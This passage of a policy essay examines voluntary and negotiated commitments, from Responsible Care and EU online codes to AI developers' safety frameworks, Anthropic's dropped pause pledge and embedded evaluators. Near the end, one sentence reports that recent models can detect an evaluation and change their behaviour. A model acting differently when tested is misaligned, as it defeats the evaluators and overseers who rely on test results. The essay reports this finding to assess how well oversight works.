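| Carmakers' 1998 promise | Carmakers and the European Commission | None | Laboratory tests | Missed | No good estimate |
| EU car regulation | EU legislators | Binding, with fines | Laboratory tests | Ratings down 14% by 2011 | Smaller on the road than in the tests |
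| FSA salt targets | Agency, after consulting industry | None, but ministers threatened a law | Agency's food database and urine surveys | No overall rate | Salt intake fell faster than under the next scheme |
| Responsibility Deal | Mostly industry | None | Companies' own reports, many missing | Unknown | At most about a quarter of food actions clearly new |
| Dutch energy agreements | Government and industry | Usually binding in the 1990s | Firms' compulsory reports | About 2% improvement a year | A quarter to a half of the savings |

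In the energy and car cases, negotiated targets differed from the alternative in legal force or price as well as in who drafted them. Only the two salt schemes had the same legal force, but monitoring and the threat of legislation changed along with the drafters. These cases therefore cannot show what joint drafting does by itself. They are better evidence that joint drafting cannot make up for weak monitoring or loose terms, because the British agreements and the Responsibility Deal both gave industry a large say and produced little that researchers could credit to them.

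The cases are also a poor guide to how often negotiation works, because researchers can study only schemes that produce usable data. Schemes tied to a tax discount or a national health survey produce more than most. A typical pledge may have done better or worse than these, but there wouldn't be enough data to tell.

### Reviews across many schemes

Reviews that pool many schemes reduce the risk of relying on a few unusual cases. Scholars usually cite Darnall and Sides (2008), a statistical analysis of voluntary environmental programmes in the United States, for finding that firms that joined did not improve more than firms that stayed out, and for warning that programmes in which members monitor themselves do especially badly. They usually cite Borck and Coglianese (2009) for the more cautious view that some programmes bring modest gains but few studies separate those gains from the selection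 effect.

Both reviews mainly cover programmes whose terms a public agency or an industry body had written before most members joined. These programmes resemble EMAS more than the German or Dutch agreements, so the reviews can show whether joining a scheme changes a firm's behaviour, but not whether helping to write it does. Joint drafting could work better than these averages suggest, but the British agreements, whose members bargained over their targets, provide little evidence that it does.

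*The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a more recent systematic review of public health agreements between governments and food companies, found four studies of England's Responsibility Deal and four of three partnerships in the United States. Eight studies are a small evidence base for a policy that many governments favour.

One of the American partnerships repeats the British problem with baselines. Sixteen large food manufacturers came together in October 2009 and formally pledged in May 2010 to sell a trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007. When they made the pledge, more than two of the five years between the baseline and the deadline had passed, so they could count any fall in sales over those years, including any caused by the recession, towards their target.

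## Reputation and public measurement

Courts do not enforce non-binding agreements, so people who defend them usually rely on a company's reputation to make it comply. The company makes a public promise, which gives outsiders a standard to judge it by, and someone checks whether it meets that standard. If it falls short, an audience it depends on, such as customers, investors or a regulator, finds out and reacts. The company keeps its promise if it would lose more from that reaction than it would gain by breaking the promise.

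Suppose breaking a promise saves a firm $2 million and a public scandal would cost it $10 million. If there is a 40% chance that anyone notices, and a 40% chance that customers then hear about it and care, the expected loss is 16% of $10 million, or $1.6 million, so the firm does better by breaking the promise. If a monitoring body raised the chance of detection to 90%, the expected loss would be $3.6 million and the firm would keep its promise.

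Reputational pressure can fail in several ways. If a firm promises only "reasonable efforts", nobody can show that it broke the promise. Even if the promise is precise, nobody may measure the result, and England's Responsibility Deal was weaker on this point than the earlier salt targets. A firm that sells solvents to other factories may have no customers who care about its emissions. Even when people do care, they may be unable to tell which firm is to blame.

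That last problem is common because firms in an industry often share a reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) points out that a failure of self-regulation often hurts the whole industry. If 20 equal firms split the $10 million loss, the firm that broke its promise loses only $0.5 million, so breaking it is profitable even if the public is certain to find out. However, the largest firms lose so much when the industry looks bad that they may pay for improvements even if smaller rivals do nothing.

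### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme, which began in Canada, in October 1989. Accidents such as the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

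The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, made the programme a condition of membership. The industry wrote the terms without the government, so its members should have felt at least as much ownership of them as firms that negotiate with a regulator. The terms covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which, as King and Lenox note, a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each year, every company sent the association a self-assessment of its progress, signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

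King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. Some scholars expected the programme to work without penalties, because chief executives would be embarrassed in front of their peers if they lagged behind, and because members would adopt new norms and share technical knowledge. Others expected the shared membership label to make the worst polluters harder for outsiders to identify, so that those firms could reduce their efforts.

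The study used a public register in which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. It covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. It scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level predicted from its size and its narrow branch of the industry.

Members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other firms, and dirtier than other firms of their size and branch. Selection was the opposite in the cleaner furnaces example, where the firms that signed were already improving. However, this does not show that dirty firms joined to hide. Companies that joined after 1990 resembled existing members, and many of the 130 participants in 1990 presumably already belonged to the association for other reasons.

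Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant in the basic comparison, but not when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. That stricter method can estimate the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it had little data. King and Lenox therefore say that the programme brought no detectable improvement, and are cautious about claiming that it did harm.

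The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began. Members kept improving at about their earlier pace, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Anyone looking only at members' emissions would have seen a steady fall and might have credited the programme with it.

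Economists who compared plants between 1988 and 2001 found a worse result, estimating that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-members' plants. But there is also evidence that the programme made accidents less likely. This pattern fits the reputation argument fairly well, because neighbours and newspapers are more likely to notice an explosion than slightly excessive emissions.

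### Adding outside certification

According to King in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, effective programmes have a threat behind them, from campaigners or the government, and evaluate members impartially, often through third parties. Responsible Care moved towards impartial evaluation by making outside certification compulsory from 2005.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at others. On average, they found no discernible effect of certification. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect.

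These studies do not rule out an effect, especially on accidents, which are rare enough that a modest improvement is hard to detect. But the codes' terms may explain the result. If the codes mainly require a company to have certain procedures, a certifier can confirm that a plant has a programme for reducing waste without checking how much waste it releases. Better checking then improves the evidence of compliance without reducing pollution.

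### The EU code on hate speech

Unlike Responsible Care, the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech was drafted with government involvement. Its monitors repeatedly measured the same outcome. According to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025), the European Commission developed the voluntary text in 2016 with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The companies' main commitment was to review most reported hate speech within 24 hours and remove whatever was illegal.

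To test this, organisations that campaign against hate speech reported posts they considered illegal, usually over about six weeks. They first reported as ordinary users. If that failed, they could use special channels that the platforms reserve for expert organisations. The table shows the share of reported content that the companies removed. The dates are those of publication.

| Monitoring round | All companies | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
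|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| May 2017 | 59% | 67% | 66% | 37% |
| January 2018 | 70% | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| February 2019 | 72% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| October 2021 | 63% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

The rise to 2019 is the strongest evidence for the code. ITPro's *European Commission says tech giants are more effectively examining illegal hate speech* reported that year's figures as a marked improvement since 2016. But nobody had used the same test across the EU before the code began, so there is no earlier trend to compare the rise with. Germany also passed a law in 2017 allowing fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to deal with illegal content. Some of the improvement may be a response to that law, or to the prospect of others like it.

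The fall is also hard to explain. By 2021 the threat of regulation was at its strongest, because the EU was preparing a binding law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. But a threat encourages voluntary effort only if that effort might prevent the law, and by then the companies could expect the law whatever they did. The pandemic may also have drawn moderators away from hate speech to false claims about health.

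Authorship does not explain the differences between platforms. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter helped write the code, yet Twitter never removed more than half of what monitors reported. TikTok, which joined in 2020 and had no part in the drafting, removed 80% of reported content in the 2021 round, more than any of those three. In 2022 it removed 60%, less than YouTube and Facebook but more than Twitter. One late joiner is limited evidence, but its record does not suggest that drafting the code made platforms take it more seriously.

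The figures also show that companies can fully comply while their performance gets worse. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that the share of notices the companies reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90.4% in 2020 to 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. Every company still met its commitment, which was to review only a majority of notices in that time. The average removal rate held up in 2022 mainly because of YouTube, and would have fallen to about 60% if YouTube had stayed at its 2021 rate.

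The organisations and the companies sometimes disagree about what is illegal, so a removal rate of 100% would not be the right target. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the cases and YouTube 3%. A platform could raise its rate by deleting lawful posts that campaigners dislike, and this would count as an improvement in the test.

### Platforms that know they are being watched

The Commission told companies roughly when to expect a round, but not the exact dates. Michalon quotes a participant who said that nobody at the companies' European headquarters took sick leave or holidays during the test. A Commission official conceded that companies probably knew when they were being tested, but disputed that this affected their behaviour. In surveys in 2019 and 2022, Michalon asked the participating organisations how well the official reports represented the platforms' everyday conduct. The average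 answer was about 2.7 out of 5.

Some of these organisations ran their own unannounced rounds, often with EU money. In the first series, from 2019 and 2020, most platforms removed content within 24 hours more often during the official rounds than during the unannounced ones. INACH, the International Network Against Cyber Hate, helped coordinate a later series and found in 2021 that platforms removed somewhat more during the official round.

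The largest gap between official and unannounced monitoring appeared in 2022. *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) describes an unannounced round in five countries that began ten days after the official one ended. YouTube removed 37% of the reported content, compared with 92% in the official round, and responded to none of the reports. The other platforms' removal rates were similar in both rounds, and TikTok's was higher in the unannounced one. The unannounced round covered only 269 cases across five platforms, so some of these figures are based on a few dozen reports or fewer. Still, the YouTube gap is too large to dismiss, and it casts doubt on the rise in YouTube's official removal rate, the only one to increase that year.

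Michalon notes that the Commission and the platforms both had an interest in figures that made the code look effective. To its credit, the Commission also paid for monitoring that could embarrass it. It cancelled the official round in 2024 while it and the companies were revising the code, but 20 organisations ran one anyway. The table compares their results, from Berecz and Hofacker's *Monitoring Report 2024* (2024), with those of the next official round, in late 2025, from INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026).

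| Platform | Removed after ordinary users' reports, 2024 | Same, 2025 | Removed after reports through expert channels, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 37% | 60% | 72% | 36% |
| Instagram | 41% | 39% | 68% | 17% |
| TikTok | 50% | 62% | 48% | 67% |
| Twitter/X | 40% | 53% | 42% | 53% |
| YouTube | 10% | 27% | 16% | No figure |

INACH calls the 2025 results considerably better overall, and most platforms did improve in their treatment of ordinary users. But the rates for expert channels at Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, fell by half or more. Some of the drop may be because organisations often save these channels for posts that a platform has already refused to remove.

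By the 2025 round, the code was no longer purely voluntary. In January 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed a revised version under the Digital Services Act, and the largest platforms must now have independent auditors check their compliance each year. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reports that the five platforms tested still reviewed the majority of notices within 24 hours. INACH's figures show that YouTube did so in only 20% of cases and gave no sign of a review in 74%. The two counts may treat unanswered or disputed reports differently. Every tested platform except X classed a significant share of cases as disputed or as errors, many of them apparently because reporters had used the wrong channel. The Commission also warns that the 2025 results are not comparable with earlier rounds, so nobody can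 yet tell whether the audits have changed anything.

Platforms may respond differently to ordinary users than to monitors. The Slovak organisation digiQ reports in INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content it flagged through expert channels. When digiQ used the public form, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a report. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online.

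### The EU code on disinformation

The Commission also relied on reputation to deal with disinformation. At its request, Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations drafted a code of practice, which they signed in October 2018. Media companies, academics and fact-checkers on an advisory panel objected that the code had no measurable objectives, so nobody would be able to monitor progress.

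Later checks confirmed this. In 2020 a group of national media regulators concluded that the platforms had not given enough detail, particularly about individual countries, for anyone to verify their reports. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending and policy, judged that the code had not held platforms accountable.

The 2022 version was much more specific, with 44 commitments broken down into 128 measures. It had 34 signatories at launch, who could still choose which commitments to accept, and the largest platforms had to report every six months. When the first reports appeared in early 2023, the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's for its lack of data, and Twitter left the code that May. A company that cares little about a regulator's good opinion can respond to public criticism by leaving instead of improving, and the code imposed no penalty for leaving.

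In February 2025 the Commission and the board endorsed this code too under the Digital Services Act, with effect from July. Signatories restated their commitments before the code gained that status. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos, and that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Other large platforms also signed up to fewer measures than in 2022, and fact-checking was among the areas they cut.

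If companies promise more when nobody can hold them to it, as some governments seem to do in non-binding treaties, we would expect them to drop some commitments when auditors are about to check them. Other explanations are possible, since Google argued that fact-checking did not suit its services, and American politics had turned against the practice by then. But commitments that a company drops when an audit is near were probably not constraining it much.

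X, formerly Twitter, remains a signatory of the hate speech code. One reason may be that the hate speech it covers is already a crime throughout the EU, so signatories mostly commit to doing quickly what the law would require anyway. Most disinformation is legal, so a promise to act against it goes beyond what the law requires.

### Design features of treaties that worked

Treaties allow a broader test of whether publicity is enough, because many require governments to report on their conduct or submit to outside review. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and co-authors published a synthesis of 224 studies of treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a statistical analysis of the 82 better-designed ones. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced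 their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable effect.

The analysis of treaties outside trade and finance also covered four design features: complaint procedures, oversight by some body, transparency requirements, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Reputation depends on oversight and transparency, but treaties with these features did no better than those without them.

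This is evidence against relying on publicity alone, but it is weaker than it seems because governments do not add design features at random. They may demand more oversight where they expect cheating, which would make oversight look useless even if it helped. The researchers also combined these very different outcomes by converting them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A study with four times as much data would typically give a Z-statistic twice as large for the same effect, so the results partly reflect how much data each study had.

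The synthesis also offers some evidence that writing an agreement changes those who write it. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation may influence governments more than the legal commitment that follows. However, as with the IMF's Article VIII, governments may sign only once they are ready to act, so a larger effect at signing does not prove that negotiation persuaded them.

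There is also suggestive evidence that treaties achieved less when more countries took part in negotiating them. Poirier and Hoffman attribute this to the need for consensus, which leads negotiators to weaken the terms until every country can accept them. If so, including more parties in the drafting may give more of them a sense of ownership but produce a text that requires less.

The treaty with the most harmful measured effects was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman think repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. King and Lenox feared that chemical companies could similarly improve their reputations by making promises without doing the work to keep them.

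## Incentives of AI developers that sign

An AI developer's gain from breaking a promise depends on its rivals. Suppose several developers and a government jointly draft a promise that each developer will test its most capable models and withhold any it cannot make safe. A developer that keeps the promise earns trust from customers, officials and its own staff, and may help persuade a government that no law is needed. But it also pays for the tests and releases its models later, and rivals that skip the tests can take its customers in the meantime. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the firms would be better off if all were careful, but each is under pressure to cut corners in case the others do.

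### When keeping a promise pays

The earlier example of a firm facing a scandal involved a single loss. A developer that breaks its word may lose something in every later period, such as government contracts or staff who no longer trust it. Let G be the one-off gain from breaking the promise, q the chance that outsiders detect the breach, and L the loss in each later period if they do. The weight on the future, δ (delta), is how much the firm values a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. The later losses are worth δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL/(1−δ). The firm therefore keeps its promise if:

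G ≤ q × δL/(1−δ)

Suppose G is 10 and L is 4. The table shows how likely detection must be for different values of δ.

| Weight on the future (δ) | Value today of all later losses | Detection needed to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 62.5% |
| 0.7 | 9.3 | Even certain detection is not enough |
| 0.6 | 6 | Even certain detection is not enough |

With these values of G and L, monitoring cannot work at all once δ falls below 10/14, or about 0.71.

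Even patient managers may have a low δ if they believe that whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first will no longer need anyone's trust and that the other firms' reputations will no longer matter. Suppose a firm with a δ of 0.8 sees a 25% chance each period that somebody wins the race for good. A loss next period then matters only if the race is still open, which lowers the effective δ to 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. At that level no monitoring body could hold the firm to its promise, even though it is as patient as before. The same belief raises G, because a few months' lead becomes worth more.

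Joint drafting could raise L by making a breach more embarrassing, or lower the expected gain from racing ahead by reassuring each firm about its rivals. Neither effect helps much when δ is very low.

The formula describes a firm that secretly breaks its promise. A firm can also openly change the promise. Detection is then certain, but the loss may be smaller because the firm has been candid and customers may have no stricter rival to turn to.

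### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

If people keep promises because they helped write them, companies should be most likely to keep the ones they wrote alone. AI developers have published many such promises in frontier safety frameworks, in which they set risk thresholds for their most capable models and say what they will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

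Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

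The company's main reason is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to a summary on Slashdot, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

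Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Politicians had also turned against regulation. Some safeguards for later levels may be impossible for one company alone, since the research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security against theft would probably need help from national security agencies.

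Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive weakens any promise that depends on a test the company grades itself, because the company can interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor and avoid its obligation without a breach that outsiders could detect.

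The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Others recall employees saying in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which also stopped being true. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, and the second version said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But thezvi thinks the impression of a firm commitment brought Anthropic support, and that dropping the commitment makes future agreements between developers and governments harder. He does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he prefers an open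 withdrawal to a quiet breach.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting high risk but justifying the model's release will have less impact. They later became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely and partly because the new policy requires regular public risk reports. Those reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

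This is poor evidence that a sense of ownership makes people keep their promises. Habryka believes that the senior employees who drafted the original promise almost certainly took part in the decision to change it. If so, their sense of ownership did not stop them from changing it.

The policy appears to have had some effect. Anthropic says it led the company to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards as a precaution, although it was not sure that its model had crossed the threshold. It says the cost was reasonable. The company therefore kept its promise where G was modest and withdrew it where G looked very large, roughly as the condition predicts. Only Anthropic can say how much of this safety work it would have done anyway, so it is uncertain how much the policy changed.

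A simple compliance record would not show the withdrawal. According to Anthropic, it changed the promise before it had faced a situation in which a pause would put it behind less careful rivals. The change log in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026.

Google's handling of a different promise was similar. Wildeford recounts that in 2018, after employees protested a military contract, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It formally removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation.

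### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI now say in their policies what they will do if rivals are less careful. These clauses have become broader over time.

| Policy | What rivals do | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless rival is about to cause a global catastrophe | It might loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate |
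| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It might lower its safeguards, but would keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | It will delay as needed to contain the risk, while it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | It will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |

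Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if others did not follow, while under the 2026 version it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Like the conditional cooperators in the laboratory games, developers with such policies can get stuck at a low level of cooperation if each waits for the rest. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about all of them, so a single secretive developer is enough to suspend it.

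In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets the company lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival's release has changed the risk. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and share information showing that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

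The requirement to announce any change makes this clause better than a quiet retreat, but it is weak because it compares OpenAI's safeguards with those of its rivals. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 2, the comparison alone would let OpenAI drop to just above 2. Any other developer with the same clause could do likewise, so the least careful company would set the minimum for the rest. The limit on overall risk offers some protection, but it also becomes easier to satisfy as rivals behave worse, because a second model that offers the same dangerous help adds less risk once anyone can get that help from the first.

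### The pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the same two companies made promises in the opposite direction. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside assessment. An embedded evaluator would have roughly an employee's access and could watch how a company trains a model as well as test the finished product, which could raise q considerably.

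By October, Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that it had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says it is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money, and acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.

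OpenAI had not yet named an evaluator, but said it was "actively finalizing contracts" and would give details within weeks. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Anthropic had partly implemented its pledge, while OpenAI's was still a plan. It was too early to say whether either pledge would change how the companies develop models.

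Even if both companies keep their pledges, this will only mildly test their willingness to keep promises. Admitting an evaluator burdens a company far less than holding back a model, and the condition predicts that firms will keep promises that demand little of them.

Access also raises q only if the evaluator can recognise a problem and tell someone outside. If an evaluator has a 90% chance of noticing a breach but only a 50% chance of being able to publish it, outsiders have a 45% chance of finding out, below the 62.5% needed in the example with a δ of 0.8. Recognising a problem may be difficult. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that test results often reveal little about how a system will behave elsewhere. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adds that recent models can detect an evaluation and change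 their behaviour, whereas a chemical plant's emissions do not depend on whether anyone is measuring them.

### Liability for public promises

No court will order a developer to pause just because it published a promise to do so, but American law can punish a company for misleading people about what it does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices.

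The FTC has used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of violating the settlement. A developer that claims to run safety tests it has abandoned could face a similar case. Tom's Guide reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation into AI developers. Whatever its outcome, the investigation may make companies more careful about what they claim.

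It is much easier to bring a deception case over a false claim about current practice than over a safety policy that a company dropped after announcing the change. The agency would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to pause. A first case usually ends in an order about future conduct, and large penalties apply only if the company breaks that order, so the initial L is small.

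The risk of liability can also make promises vaguer, because goals are easier to defend in court than guarantees. Anthropic describes the targets in its new safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". It gives other reasons for this choice, but any company worried about a deception case would have an incentive to use similar wording.

Negligence law applies more widely, because it allows people who suffer harm to sue. Wildeford, drawing on work by the legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that courts often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. If most developers promise and use a safeguard, that can therefore become evidence against one that omits it. By the same logic, developers face less legal risk if they all drop a safeguard, because a plaintiff will find it harder to show that leaving it out was careless.

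### State laws and federal restraint

In the United States, the threat of regulation that gives companies a reason to make concessions now comes mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois legislators have also taken up bills on the safety of the most capable models.

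Williams and Freund say that the voluntary frameworks companies wrote for themselves served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York. A company that makes a voluntary promise may therefore help shape a future legal duty. This may discourage some firms from promising much, but a careful developer could welcome it, because a law also binds its rivals and reduces what they can gain by being less careful. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for strong regulation.

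The state laws are better at exposing a breach than at preventing weak promises. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. *A deal not worth making*, an October 2025 Transformer newsletter, reported that Anthropic expected annualised revenue of at least $20 billion in 2026, or $1 million about every half hour. The fine alone would not deter a developer from breaking a promise that is expensive to keep, although the publicity might.

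Developers have also begun to separate what the law requires from what they volunteer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* remains a voluntary company policy. Anthropic also publishes a separate compliance document. This separation makes it clearer which promises an authority can enforce, but it also lets a company weaken its voluntary commitments without changing the document that regulators read.

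The federal government has made the threat of stricter rules less credible. NPR reports that the White House accord signalled no federal regulation for now, and CNBC quotes President Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and the AI industry were also pushing for a federal law to override state AI laws. Transformer noted, however, that supporters had not found even 50 Senate votes for an earlier moratorium, and that a future attempt would probably need 60. As long as developers think an override is possible, they have less reason to offer concessions to avoid stricter state laws.

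### Antitrust limits on coordination

Developers could try to solve the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing among themselves to slow down, so that none gained from racing ahead. American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between rivals to delay their products looks much like a pact to restrict supply. Good intentions are not enough to justify such a delay. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

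Courts have reason to be suspicious of cooperation on public goals, because firms have used it to hold back progress. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Firms that jointly draft a minimum standard can also reach an understanding that nobody will exceed it.

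Competition law usually allows more limited cooperation, such as sharing research on testing or helping to write technical standards, provided developers do not use the meetings to fix prices or release dates. A company can also decide alone what it will do if its rivals act carefully, as Anthropic did in 2026. This involves no agreement, although a court might infer one if several companies coordinated their announcements.

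A pact between competitors can still be unlawful when government officials attend the negotiations. Congress can provide an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives firms a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. Companies may also lobby together for a new law. Developers that want everyone to slow down therefore take less legal risk by asking a legislature to require it than by promising it to one another.

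## AI commitments without a monitoring body

A developer has little reason to keep a burdensome promise if nobody is likely to notice a breach. The three main sets of promises that AI developers have made to governments outside the EU had no monitoring body, meaning an organisation with the access and the task to check whether signatories comply. Companies made these promises at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and again at the White House in September 2026, and each time they had a larger part in writing the terms. If joint drafting can make up for missing checks, the effect should be visible in these cases.

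### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Government and industry both contributed to the text. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, officials formulated the terms in consultation with technology executives. O'Brien and Miller (2023) report in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, written for the Associated Press, that the Biden administration brokered the terms. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes the process as coordinated by the White House. Who wrote which clause isn't public.

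In September 2023, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round of commitments from Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their promises mirrored those made in July, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. These nine companies accepted a text that others had largely settled.

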